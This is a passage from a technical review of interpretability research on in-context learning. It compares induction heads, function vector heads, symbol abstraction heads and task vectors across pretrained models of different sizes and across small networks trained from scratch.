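Each step processes about 2.1 million tokens, so induction heads appeared after roughly 2 billion tokens and FV heads after about 34 billion. The induction-head figure is close to the point where Olsson and colleagues saw the token-loss difference begin to jump. Kapl and colleagues also found that FV heads emerged later than induction heads.

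Few-shot accuracy began to improve around when induction heads appeared, long before FV heads did, and continued to improve throughout training. Induction heads, or heads like them, may therefore account for some of the early improvement. The timing is approximate because there are only eight measurements per model. Removing induction heads partway through training would test this more directly than removing them from finished models.

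The connection was clearer in individual heads. Many heads that were strong FV heads at the end of training had earlier scored as high on induction as dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their FV scores rose. The heads that ended up as induction heads had low FV scores throughout training, so Yin and Steinhardt found no change in the other direction.

### Two conjectures about the connection

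Yin and Steinhardt offer two possible explanations, which they present as conjectures.

The first explanation is that induction heads are an early version of FV heads. A model would learn the simpler mechanism first, and some heads would later replace it with one that is better at learning from examples. This fits the one-way change from induction heads to FV heads during training, the later appearance of FV heads and their deeper position in the network. It also fits the small effect of removing purer induction heads from trained models. But it doesn't explain why some FV heads have low induction scores throughout training.

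The second conjecture is that FV heads combine induction with another mechanism. A head's induction score would then fall because its attention becomes more varied, not because it stops doing induction. This would explain why induction and FV scores are correlated. The function induction heads described by Ye and colleagues are one example, though their link to FV heads is uncertain. Yang and colleagues' symbolic induction heads, whose scores closely tracked FV scores on one task, may be a closer match.

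Yin and Steinhardt's main objection to the second conjecture is that removing FV heads without significant induction scores still lowers few-shot accuracy a lot. If induction were an essential part of the FV mechanism, these heads should matter less. But they excluded only the top 2% of induction heads, so the FV heads they removed may still have done some induction. The conjectures are also compatible, since a head could begin with induction and add another function later.

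They suggested testing the first conjecture by removing induction heads during training. Şahin and colleagues' altered model comes close to this test. During training, 12 of the normal model's 128 heads reached an induction attention score above 0.8, compared with one in the altered model. Among the ten highest-scoring heads in each model, six in the altered model and two in the normal model made the token they should have copied less likely.

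The FV heads that formed in the altered model were still important for tasks that copying can't solve. When the examples didn't contain the answer, the two models also began to learn such tasks at similar points in training. These results are evidence against the idea that a model must develop many strong induction heads before FV heads can form.

The experiment doesn't rule out a weaker version of the conjecture, because some induction-like attention survived. Some of that attention may not need training. When Şahin and colleagues gave a randomly initialised model information about preceding tokens from a partly trained one, its highest induction score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. FV heads might develop from weak tendencies like these. Training also stopped at step 19,900, soon after the step where Yin and Steinhardt saw FV heads emerge, so the experiment gives little information about how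 FV heads develop later. A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters and two additional runs with different random seeds showed similar trends.

### FV scores show no clear trend with size

Yin and Steinhardt found no clear trend in FV scores with model size, either in each model's highest score or in the average of its top 2%, although few-shot accuracy relies more on FV heads in larger models. Pythia 1B and 1.4B had much higher maximum scores than the other models, while Pythia 70M and Llama 2 7B had very low ones. Induction scores were similar at all sizes.

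They suggest that each head's size relative to the model may matter more. They also tested function vectors directly by adding them to prompts with shuffled examples. The vectors restored most of the accuracy the model had with correct examples, except in Pythia 2.8B.

| Model | Total heads | Dimensions per head | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 48 | 64 | Very low FV scores |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 256 | High maximum FV score |
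| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 128 | High maximum FV score |
| GPT-2 XL (1.6B) | 1,200 | 64 | Function vectors work |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1,024 | 80 | Function vectors work poorly |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,024 | 128 | Very low FV scores |

Head dimension can't be the whole explanation. GPT-2 XL has smaller heads than Pythia 2.8B, yet its function vectors work. Pythia 6.9B has the same number and dimension of heads as Llama 2 7B, but doesn't share its unusually low scores. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that other architectural differences may explain Llama's scores.

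The scores may also differ because more heads contribute to the task in some models. An FV score measures the effect of one head alone, whereas the ablations remove a fixed percentage of all heads. If three heads in a small model each raise the probability of the right answer by 0.03, and 20 heads in a large model each raise it by 0.01, the large model has lower scores, but its heads may have a greater combined effect.

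*Steering off Course* (2025) provides some evidence that the number of heads needed varies. Function vectors for translating from English worked better with 64 or 128 heads than with 2, 16 or 32, while those for translating into English and for factual knowledge worked best with relatively few. Models trained further after pretraining did better than their base versions, particularly when the vectors used more heads.

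Kapl and colleagues' grown model finished training with lower FV scores than an ordinary model of the same size (3 billion parameters), but did better on the 19 few-shot tasks. So although FV scores are useful for ranking heads within a model, they are a poor guide to which of two models will learn better from examples.

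## How small a pretrained model can be and still show these heads

Much of the evidence for abstract heads comes from models with several billion parameters. Smaller pretrained models might lack these heads or have weaker versions of them. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that Pythia 70M may be too small for function vector (FV) heads to form, although Llama 2 7B also has very low FV scores. Yang and colleagues suggest that symbolic mechanisms may emerge only once the model or its training data reaches a certain size.

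Patching several heads at once could help distinguish a small model with many weak heads of this kind from one with none. Suppose 20 heads each shift the answer very slightly. Patching any one of them might seem to do nothing, but patching all 20 together should have a clear effect. If the model has no such heads, the combined patch should do nothing either. Published comparisons of small models mostly score one head at a time, so the smallest size at which these heads are found depends on how researchers decide whether a head counts.

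### How studies decide that a head exists

Yin and Steinhardt count the top 2% of a model's heads by FV score as its FV heads, so every model has some by this definition, even if they are weak. Choosing a fixed number of heads has the same limitation. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) builds function vectors from 100 heads in Llama 3.2-3B, the same number as in models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, but this doesn't show that all 100 heads in the smaller model carry task information.

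Yang and colleagues instead use a permutation test, which compares each head's score with what chance would produce:

1. For each prompt, the researcher records how strongly the model favours the answer that the patch should produce over the original answer, before and after patching the head.
2. The researcher swaps the "before" and "after" values for a random half or so of the prompts and recalculates the average change. If the head has no effect, swapping should make little difference.
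3. After 5,000 repetitions, the researcher sets a threshold that chance scores would exceed anywhere in the model less than 5% of the time.
4. A head counts as significant only if its real score is above this threshold.

If this method finds no significant heads in a model, the heads may be absent, or their effects may be too small to meet the threshold.

### Thirteen models on the ABA and ABB task

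In the later version of their paper, Yang and colleagues apply the test to 13 models from four families. The prompts follow the rule ABA or ABB, as in their main experiments, but contain ten examples instead of two. They measure accuracy on 500 prompts for each rule.

The table gives the score of the strongest significant head for each stage (marking roles, predicting the next role and retrieving its token). These scores are approximate, read from the colour scales of the published plots.

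| Model | Parameters | Attention heads | Accuracy | Symbol abstraction | Symbolic induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 144 | Low | None | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 335 million | 384 | Low | 0.15 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 720 | Low | 0.04 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 1,200 | Low | None | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Gemma-2 | 2 billion | 208 | Nearly perfect | 1.6 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
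| Gemma-2 | 9 billion | 672 | Nearly perfect | 1.2 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-2 | 27 billion | 1,472 | Nearly perfect | 0.8 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 784 | Nearly perfect | 5.2 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 1,920 | Nearly perfect | 0.4 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 2,560 | Nearly perfect | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 5,120 | Nearly perfect | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
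| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 1,024 | Nearly perfect | 1.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Llama-3.1 | 70 billion | 5,120 | Nearly perfect | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

All nine Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models have significant heads of all three kinds, in the expected order from early to late layers. Yang and colleagues call the evidence robust in these families but more equivocal in GPT-2.

Among the newer models, the smallest one tested in each family has the highest score for its strongest symbol abstraction head. This doesn't mean that small models are better at abstraction, because logit changes may not be comparable across models and larger models may divide the work among more heads. Still, the scores show no sign that these heads fade gradually as model size decreases from 70 billion to 2 billion parameters.

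Symbol abstraction heads have a much weaker effect in the GPT-2 models than in Gemma-2 2B. The strongest such head in each model raises the odds of the expected answer by a factor of about 1.16 in GPT-2 Medium, 1.04 in GPT-2 Large, and about 5 in Gemma-2 2B.

Yang and colleagues also analysed the two rules separately. All four GPT-2 models had a few significant symbol abstraction heads on ABA problems, with top scores of about 0.24 in Medium and 0.10 in the others, but none had any on ABB problems. Averaging the two rules therefore hid the few heads in GPT-2 Small and XL. But a head that marks roles should be able to change the answer under either rule. An effect on only one rule could have a simpler cause, such as interference with whatever GPT-2 uses to recognise ABA.

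GPT-2's other scores suggest that the model does some role processing. Its strongest symbolic induction heads score between 2.4 and 4.8, higher than those in Llama-3.1 70B. The score averages the effects of patching from ABB prompts into ABA prompts and from ABA into ABB. A head that merely wrote a particular token would tend to push the answer the expected way in one direction and the wrong way in the other, so its average would be close to zero. The positive averages suggest that these heads carry some information about the rule.

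That information might come from many early heads that are each too weak to pass the test, which would support the view that small models have weaker heads. Alternatively, GPT-2 might compare the tokens in some other way, for example at the line break after the third item. The test for symbol abstraction heads would miss that comparison because it patches only the third item of each example. In that case GPT-2 could lack symbol abstraction heads and still have some information about the rule.

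### Why GPT-2 cannot settle the question

GPT-2 is the only family in the comparison with models below 2 billion parameters and the only one that does badly on the task. The association between good performance and symbol abstraction heads therefore depends on comparing GPT-2 with the other families, which differ from it in more than size.

Low accuracy makes the scores hard to interpret. In the earlier version of their paper, Yang and colleagues patched only prompts that the model had answered correctly. The later version states this restriction for the attention measurements and the two analogy tasks, but not for the patching test on the 13 models. Either choice, keeping only correctly answered prompts or using all of them, can make useful heads look weak in a model that often guesses.

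Suppose a model applies the rule on 20% of prompts and otherwise picks one of the two tokens at random. It gets 60% right, the first 20% by applying the rule and another 40% by luck. If a head has a score of 0.6 when the model applies the rule and zero when it guesses, the results are:

| Prompts included | Average score of the head |
|---|---|
| Only those where the model applies the rule | 0.60 |
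| All correct answers | 0.20 |
| All prompts | 0.12 |

Restricting the analysis to correct answers removes wrong guesses but keeps lucky ones. Low accuracy could therefore cause the test to miss heads that the model has, or the model could have low accuracy because it lacks these heads.

GPT-2 is also five years older than Google's Gemma-2. OpenAI released it in 2019 and trained it on much less text. The largest GPT-2 model, GPT-2 XL, has 1.5 billion parameters, and the smallest of the newer models, Gemma-2 2B, has about 2 billion. Yet GPT-2 XL does poorly with ten examples, while Gemma-2 2B is nearly perfect. Size could explain this gap only if the ability appears abruptly between 1.5 and 2 billion parameters, so a difference in training seems at least as likely.

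The number of heads doesn't explain the gap either. GPT-2 XL has almost six times as many heads as Gemma-2 2B, so keeping the false-positive rate at 5% requires a higher threshold, but only by about 13% if the chance scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both models. Spreading the same work over more heads is also unlikely to explain the gap, because Llama-3.1 8B has about as many heads as GPT-2 XL and its strongest symbol abstraction head scores 1.2.

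The GPT-2 family provides a cleaner comparison, since its four models were trained on the same web text. From Small to XL, the number of parameters increases twelvefold, but the symbol abstraction scores don't rise. More parameters alone were evidently not enough with GPT-2's training, but this doesn't show that a small model would also fail with modern training.

Li and Webb found that a network with GPT-2 Small's configuration forms symbol abstraction heads when it trains only on a similar task, so this architecture with 124 million parameters is enough in principle. Pretraining is harder, because the same parameters also have to model general text.

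Attention design may still affect how easy the heads are to find. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) measured token induction scores in Pythia, where every head has its own keys and values, and in Qwen2.5, where groups of heads share them. Pythia-160M had one dominant induction head, in layer 8. In Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B, high scores were scattered across many heads, with no clearly dominant layer. Qwen2.5-1.5B had fewer active heads, mostly around layers 14 to 20, and Qwen2.5-7B had notably fewer high-scoring heads than Pythia-6.9B.

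GPT-2 has the same kind of attention as Pythia, while Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 share keys and values among heads, as Qwen2.5 does. Pythia seems to spread induction across many heads. If GPT-2 does the same with role information, testing one head at a time would underestimate it. This is only a possibility, because the comparison of Pythia and Qwen2.5 covered only token induction, and the two families also differ in their training data.

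### The smallest models for each mechanism

The table lists the smallest pretrained model in which researchers have reported each mechanism. "Not found" means researchers tested a smaller model and did not find the mechanism. "Not tested" means there is no known test on a smaller model.

| Mechanism | Smallest model with a positive report | Smallest model tested | Test | Negative or mixed results | Below the smallest positive |
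|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FV heads | Pythia 70M | Pythia 70M | Adding the function vector to prompts with shuffled answers | Very low FV scores in Pythia 70M and Llama 2 7B; the vector works poorly in Pythia 2.8B | Not tested |
| Task vectors | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 2.8B | Inserting the vector into a prompt with no examples | Pythia 2.8B lost most of its accuracy at translating into Spanish | Not tested |
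| Concept induction heads | Şahin and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model | The same model | Head scores | Weak separation from token induction heads in Pythia-6.9b | Not tested |
| Symbol abstraction heads | Gemma-2 2B | GPT-2 Small (124 million) | Patching the third item of each example | No reliable heads in any of the four GPT-2 models | Not found |
| Symbolic induction heads | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Small | Patching the last position, with the rule changed | None in the 13 models | Not tested |
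| Retrieval heads | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Small | Patching the last position, with the tokens changed | None in the 13 models | Not tested |

Of the three kinds of head, only symbol abstraction heads have a clear negative result in smaller models. The positive results for the other two kinds are less secure in GPT-2 Small than in Gemma-2 2B, because GPT-2 Small does the task poorly and there is no clear evidence that it has the stage that should supply the roles.

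FV heads have been studied the most thoroughly at small sizes. Six of Yin and Steinhardt's twelve models have fewer than 1 billion parameters, and function vectors worked on shuffled prompts in all six. They worked poorly in only one of the larger models, Pythia 2.8B. The test covered 40 tasks, with 1,000 new examples per task, and compared the function vectors with vectors built from random heads. Even the vector from Pythia 70M worked, although it is the average output of a single head.

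The low FV score in Pythia 70M doesn't necessarily contradict this. The test measures recovery relative to what the model can already do, so if a small model gains little from correct examples, its function vector has little to restore. Together with the weak scores, the result suggests that small models can have FV heads with small effects. It doesn't support a minimum size that applies to all models. Yin and Steinhardt also see their results as evidence against strong versions of universality, the idea that different models learn the same mechanisms, because the relative importance of FV heads and induction heads changes with scale.

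The smallest models studied for concept induction heads have about 1 billion parameters. Şahin and colleagues used models of this size, while Feucht and colleagues tested only larger ones. The pronoun heads in OLMo-2-1B may be a different kind of head.

Below 1 billion parameters, researchers have better evidence for token induction heads than for abstract ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance without their token induction heads, while a 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance despite a severe drop in performance. The larger model might have used another mechanism, perhaps an abstract one, or weaker induction heads that the selection missed. The experiment didn't identify what remained.

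None of these studies covers closed frontier models, because patching and ablation require access to a model's internal activations, which companies don't normally give to outside researchers. Published tests of these abstract heads use models with public weights or ones the researchers trained themselves. The largest model in the 13-model comparison is Qwen2.5 72B.

The missing tests on small models are much easier to run. Yang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 only at 7 billion parameters and above, but the family also includes models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion. Testing these would extend the comparison below the size of GPT-2 XL without switching to a much older family. If the 0.5-billion-parameter model could do the ABA task and had significant symbol abstraction heads, GPT-2's failure would seem to result mainly from its training. If the Qwen model failed, patching all its early heads together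 would help show whether it had weak role information or none.

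## What small networks trained from scratch show about size and data

Comparing published models can't show whether GPT-2's weak results on ABA and ABB patterns come from its size or its training. Researchers can separate the two by training small networks from scratch on artificial tasks, changing the data while keeping the network the same, or the reverse. Li and Webb did this with the same kind of pattern and concluded that symbolic mechanisms form mainly because of varied training data rather than the network's architecture. Other studies also found that data matter a great deal, but size still had an effect in several of them, and a larger network sometimes kept a less general solution for longer than a smaller one.

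### A different way to apply the rule

Li and Webb used the settings of GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Their network has about 86 million parameters at a vocabulary of 100. Each prompt contains one complete example and the first two tokens of another. With ordinary words standing in for arbitrary tokens, a prompt might be

dog cup dog pen hat

The example follows ABA, so the answer is "pen". If the prompt began "dog cup cup", the rule would be ABB and the answer "hat".

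Three heads in an early layer passed the kinds of tests Yang and colleagues used to find symbol abstraction heads in pretrained models.

However, the network seemed to apply the rule by rotating parts of the residual stream. It did not form the symbolic induction heads and retrieval heads that large pretrained models use. At the last position, early layers store "pen" in a subspace for role A and "hat" in a subspace for role B. Later layers then rotate the two subspaces so that the right token ends up in the fixed part of the residual stream where the network reads its answer. In Li and Webb's account, this rotation happens for ABA prompts but not for ABB prompts.

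To check this, they kept the same two tokens in the unfinished example and trained a linear classifier on ABA prompts to detect which of them was the answer. The answer is the token with role A under ABA, but the token with role B under ABB. When they tested the classifier on ABB prompts, it picked the token with role A every time in the first five layers and the right answer every time from the eighth layer on. The reverse test, from ABB to ABA, gave the same pattern. This shows where the information changes from role to answer, but it doesn't prove that a rotation causes the change.

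Li and Webb suggest that the other two kinds of head may form only when there are more rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies. The prompt format may also matter, because a symbolic induction head has nothing to combine when the prompt contains a single example.

### Swapping one role for the other

To compare many networks, Li and Webb measured how often they could change the answer by changing the role stored at the third token. For each layer, they averaged the residual stream at that token over 1,000 ABA prompts to get a vector e_A, and over 1,000 ABB prompts to get e_B. The two sets of prompts used the same tokens, so the difference between the averages reflects the rule. For a new ABA prompt with residual stream z at the third token, they then set

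new z = z − e_A + e_B

in every layer at once. For an ABB prompt, they subtracted e_B and added e_A. The tokens in the prompt stay the same, but a network that relies on the stored role should now apply the other rule and answer "hat" instead of "pen".

flip rate = prompts where the network switches to the other rule's answer / all prompts tested

If 384 of 400 test prompts switch, the flip rate is 96%. Because the test prompts use fresh tokens, a high flip rate is good evidence that the network represents roles the same way across tokens and uses those representations to answer. A low flip rate is harder to interpret, because the network might encode roles in a way that adding a fixed vector can't change, or it might not have learned the task.

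### Varying the data

Li and Webb varied the training data in four ways. They usually measured the flip rate when accuracy first reached 95%.

| What they varied | Flip rate with less varied data | Flip rate with more varied data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of distinct training prompts | Near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 |
| Number of tokens in the vocabulary | 0% with 50, 5% with 100 | Close to 100% from 500 |
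| Number of rules | 5% with two | 95% with ten |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | Near 0% with all tokens tied | 98% with none tied |

The network trained on 200 prompts memorised them and failed on new ones, so its result is little help in understanding mechanisms. The vocabulary results are more informative. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the network answered new prompts correctly, but its flip rate was only 5%. All the networks in this comparison were trained on 2 million distinct prompts, so each token appeared about 200 times as often with a vocabulary of 50 tokens as with the largest vocabulary, 10,000 tokens. Either greater variety or less practice with each token could explain the higher flip rates with larger vocabularies.

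The comparison of two and ten rules used a vocabulary of 100. The ten rules were also longer patterns, such as ABCBA, so the number of rules wasn't the only difference.

Tying tokens to roles creates a shortcut. If "dog" only fills role A in training and "cup" only fills role B, the network can identify the rule from the third token alone, without comparing it to the earlier ones. Networks trained this way did almost perfectly on prompts that kept the same roles. But when Li and Webb reversed the roles at test time, networks with a vocabulary of 100 and every token tied to a role failed. Networks with larger vocabularies still answered correctly, so the shortcut didn't always prevent networks from learning the rule.

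The appendix gives the vocabulary size in the token-tying experiment as 100. With no tokens tied, the flip rate there was 98%, which is hard to reconcile with the 5% that the vocabulary experiment found at the same size. Part of the reason may be that the token-tying experiment used 5 million training prompts instead of 2 million. The flip rate therefore seems to depend on details of training other than vocabulary size.

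Less varied data delayed the symbolic mechanism but did not prevent it. With vocabularies of 50 and 100 tokens, the flip rate rose sharply when Li and Webb kept training long after the network had mastered the task. With 50 tokens, this took about 6.5 times as many steps as reaching 95% accuracy. The delay resembles grokking, in which a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data, except that this network could already handle new prompts and what changed was how it solved them.

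A second task gave similar results. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the network has to answer "tall", which requires linking each name to its description. Li and Webb swapped the internal label that links each pair and measured how often this flipped the network's answer. The rate fell from 100% to 44% when they tied every token to one role. It was 23% with a vocabulary of five but close to 100% with larger vocabularies.

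### Varying the network

Li and Webb also trained a much smaller network, with two layers of two heads each and about 530,000 parameters, on the ABA and ABB task. With a vocabulary of 50, its flip rate was 96% when its accuracy converged, compared with 0% for the 86-million-parameter network. The small network took longer to learn the task but seemed to reach the symbolic solution directly. Li and Webb think it lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut that the larger network learned first.

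More parameters delayed the mechanism, but this comparison covers only two sizes and one small vocabulary, where the shortcut is easiest to learn.

Li and Webb tested the role of architecture by removing transformer features that might help with symbols. They used a vocabulary of 10,000 and measured flip rates at the end of training.

| Network | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 100% |
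| Separate MLP weights for each position | 100% |
| The same matrix for queries, keys and values | 100% |
| Attention scores from a small MLP instead of a dot product | About 90% |
| Plain MLP with no attention | 100% |

The plain MLP took about 40,000 steps to master the task, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. Its flip rate fell as more tokens became tied to roles.

An MLP has no attention heads, so it can't have symbol abstraction heads. It also has no separate residual stream for each token, so Li and Webb had to add the role vector to its entire hidden state. The result shows that the MLP represents the rule in a way that carries over to new tokens, but they leave open how it computes the rule. Their claim that architecture doesn't matter therefore applies to this kind of representation, not to any particular circuit. The fixed layout of the prompts probably also helps the MLP,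 because each item always reaches it through the same inputs.

### Patterns that need a second layer

Al-Saeedi and Härmä (2025), in *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models*, used more varied patterns and even smaller networks. Their patterns have eight places and three roles. For example, AABBCCAC can become 33117737 or 66227767. The network reads four strings that follow the same pattern with different digits and must predict the last digit of the fourth. A fifth of the 1,806 patterns appeared only in the test.

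All five three-layer networks scored at least 98% on the test. Four of the five two-layer networks reached at least 96%, but the other never got above 60%. The one-layer networks failed even with eight heads, the same total as the two-layer networks. Token induction also needs two layers.

In the successful networks, Al-Saeedi and Härmä found what they call an abstraction head. To predict the second digit of 66227767, the head attends to the second digit of 33117737. Copying that digit, 3, would give the wrong answer, so the head would have to pass on the digit's role instead. Despite its name, it is closer to a symbolic induction head than to a symbol abstraction head, because it looks up the matching position in an earlier example.

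Al-Saeedi and Härmä relied on attention maps for individual prompts and did not patch or remove the heads. All the strings have the same length, so a head could find the matching place by counting back a fixed number of positions. When the task listed the digits first, some networks succeeded without a head of this kind. The accuracy scores are good evidence that two layers can be enough for unfamiliar patterns, but the explanation for those scores is less certain.

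### Circuits that form in phases

ABA and ABB prompts always contain the right answer, but *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) studied a setup where copying isn't enough. Each prompt shows four items with their labels, followed by a new item. Each of three possible tasks assigns its own labels to the same items. The network has to work out the current task from the examples, then recall the label that task gives the new item.

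They trained a network with two attention layers, one head in each, and a small MLP to choose the label. Its accuracy rose in three steps:

| Phase | Accuracy | Main attention in layer 1 | Main attention in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–40% | The new item | The new item |
| 2 | About 75% | From the new item to the example labels | The new item |
| 3 | 100% | From each label to its item | From the new item to the example labels |

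In phase 1, the network does not use the examples and guesses which of the three tasks applies. In phase 3, the first layer joins each item to its label, much like a previous-token head, and the second layer collects these pairs to identify the task.

Phase 2 is more surprising, because the network reads the labels without checking which items they belong to. Minegishi and colleagues explained how this helps using a simpler version with two tasks, K items and K labels. The new item then has two possible labels. No label repeats within a task, so if one of the two appears in the examples, it must belong to another item and the other label is correct. The wrong label belongs to one of the K − 1 other items, and four of those are in the prompt. The chance of seeing it is therefore

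p = 4 / (K − 1)

and the expected accuracy is p + (1 − p)/2. This gives 79% with 8 items and 56% with 32. When they forced a network to use only this circuit, its accuracy matched the formula almost exactly.

In phase 2, the network also improved on prompts with shuffled labels. Min and colleagues found in 2022 that language models often do nearly as well when the examples have random labels as when they have correct ones, and Minegishi and colleagues suggest that a similar circuit may be responsible.

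The phases depended on the data, even with the network size fixed. With one task, there was only one jump. With 128 or 256 items, the network skipped phase 2, as expected from the formula, because the labels then help very little. Making items within a class more variable, and so harder to memorise, also made the network skip the earlier phases.

Accuracy rose more smoothly with two heads per layer because different heads developed different circuits in parallel. The attention patterns of individual heads still changed abruptly, so a smooth accuracy curve in a large model doesn't rule out sudden changes inside it.

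### When task vectors form

Small networks can also form task vectors, but not always usable ones. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained GPT-2-style networks to infer a linear function from input-output pairs. They inserted an activation from one prompt into another that contained only a new input, much as Hendel and colleagues had done with language models. In a three-layer network, this gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing. The network did better with real examples, so the vector contained much of the information about the task but not all of it.

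Task vectors formed in the small networks when each output directly followed its input, but not when a separate token stood between them, as the arrow does in Hendel and colleagues' prompts. Yang, Lin and colleagues suggest that pretrained models use the arrow's meaning to determine where to summarise the task. In their own networks, the separate token had no such meaning, and the fixed positions already showed which numbers were outputs.

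Deeper networks did not have stronger task vectors. In the three-layer network, the task information was mostly in the second layer. In deeper networks it tended to spread across layers, and in an eight-layer network the inserted vector did little better than guessing, although the network could still learn from examples. Task vectors were clearest after a few examples and became less distinct as the prompt got longer.

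They then added a second training objective, which required the network to answer using only an inserted vector and a new input. With this objective, the eight-layer network's task vectors worked almost as well as real examples if they came from a middle or late layer. The network's performance when given examples stayed about the same. A strong task vector therefore isn't necessary for learning these functions from examples, and its absence doesn't mean the network is too small.

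The extra objective did help somewhat on unfamiliar prompts. For example, networks trained with it adapted better when the task changed partway through the prompt.

### Recognising a known task or learning a new one

A network can solve a task in context by recognising it from training or by working it out from the prompt. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced these strategies to different circuits. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from K Markov chains with ten states each. A Markov chain produces a random sequence in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one.

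With few chains, the network learned to identify the current chain and recall its probabilities. Its first layer linked each state to the previous one, and its second averaged this information over the whole sequence. The average acted as a task vector. When Gibson and colleagues replaced it with the average from a sequence generated by another chain, the network used that chain's probabilities.

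With more than about 94 chains, the network instead formed an induction head, which averages over the states that followed earlier matches and so also works for chains that were not in the training data. Between roughly 94 and 7,000 chains, the induction head lasted only until further training led the network back to recognising known chains. Gibson and colleagues estimate that above 7,000 chains, the network would keep the induction head indefinitely.

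The lower threshold depends on whether the induction head or the memorisation circuit develops faster. Slowing the development of the induction head about doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorisation by telling the network which chain it was reading raised it about tenfold. The upper threshold seems to depend on how many chains the network can store.

More varied data favoured induction heads here but symbol abstraction heads in Li and Webb's experiments, so varied data doesn't always produce the more abstract mechanism. In both cases, it favoured a solution that works on new material.

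Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, studied the same choice using Markov chains, rolls of biased dice and linear regression. They defined a task vector as the average hidden state for one task minus the average for all tasks. For familiar tasks, the hidden state was close to a weighted mixture of these vectors, with weights that tracked the probability of each task. If the rolls so far make die 1 70% likely and die 2 30% likely, the task part of the hidden state is roughly

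0.7 × (vector for die 1) + 0.3 × (vector for die 2)

In Yan and colleagues' main comparison, three common tasks made up 90% of the training data and a varying number of rare tasks shared the other 10%. As the number of rare tasks increased, the network switched from recognising tasks to learning them from context. But adding rare tasks also left less data for each one. When the data per rare task was kept constant, the switch did not occur in the range they could test. Widening the network from 32 to 512 dimensions only delayed the switch.

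This suggests that the network learns from context when it sees too little of each task to memorise it. The same could be true of the tokens in Li and Webb's vocabulary experiment.

The two strategies also used different parts of the hidden state. Removing the directions that the task vectors occupy erased at least 84% of the benefit of context for the common tasks, but at most about 13% for new ones. Removing a separate set of directions erased 85% to nearly 100% of the benefit for new tasks and at most 4% for the common ones. So task vectors in these networks serve mainly to recognise the common tasks.

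### From one task to general text

Li and Webb's transformer mastered the 10,000-token version of its task after about 480,000 prompts, all of them ABA or ABB patterns. Such patterns would be a tiny part of training on general text, so a small general-purpose model might get too little training on them to form symbol abstraction heads, even though a network of its size can contain such heads.

Pretrained models provide some evidence, none of it causal. Minegishi and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL 872 movie-review prompts, each with two labelled examples. Attention from the labels to their reviews was stronger in early layers, and attention from the new review to the labels was stronger in later layers. This matches the order in phase 3 of their small network, but they averaged attention over all the heads in a layer and did not test whether the model relies on this pattern.

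Yan and colleagues examined 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on tasks such as antonyms and translation. As the prompt gained examples, the hidden state moved towards the vector for the right task. In unnatural versions of the tasks, with an altered input word or answer, the hidden state stayed mostly outside the subspace spanned by the task vectors. All the models except Gemma-3-4B showed this pattern. It suggests that general-purpose models of 0.5 billion parameters can organise familiar tasks as the small networks do, but it does not show whether they form symbol abstraction heads.

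## Whether these heads explain why larger models learn better in context

A model with 0.5 billion parameters can represent familiar tasks in much the same way as one with 8 billion, yet larger models usually do much better after seeing examples. Function vector (FV) heads may explain this gap, because removing them harms larger models more, but FV scores show no clear trend with model size. Deciding how to weigh these two findings requires knowing more about what improves as models grow.

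### Few-shot accuracy in GPT-3

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They compared zero-shot prompts, which contained only an instruction, with few-shot prompts, which usually added 10 to 100 examples. The table shows scores for four of the models on SuperGLUE (a collection of language-understanding tests), trivia questions and two-digit addition.

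| Test | Prompt | 125 million | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | No examples | 40.6 | 52.3 | 54.4 | 58.2 |
| | 32 examples | 50.2 | 63.6 | 66.9 | 73.2 |
| | Gain | 9.6 | 11.3 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| TriviaQA | No examples | 4.2 | 38.7 | 41.8 | 64.3 |
| | 64 examples | 7.0 | 51.6 | 57.5 | 71.2 |
| | Gain | 2.8 | 12.9 | 15.7 | 6.9 |
| Addition | No examples | 0.7 | 2.5 | 15.4 | 76.9 |
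| | 50 examples | 2.0 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 100.0 |
| | Gain | 1.3 | 9.4 | 40.1 | 23.1 |

Averaged over 42 benchmarks, few-shot accuracy rose faster with model size than zero-shot accuracy did. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that larger models are better at in-context learning, but warned against treating the average as a rigorous measure.

Results on individual tests vary more. On TriviaQA, accuracy with examples rose by about 64 points from the smallest model to the largest, but accuracy without examples rose by about 60, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the examples. On addition, the gain from examples shrank at 175 billion parameters because the model reached 100% accuracy.

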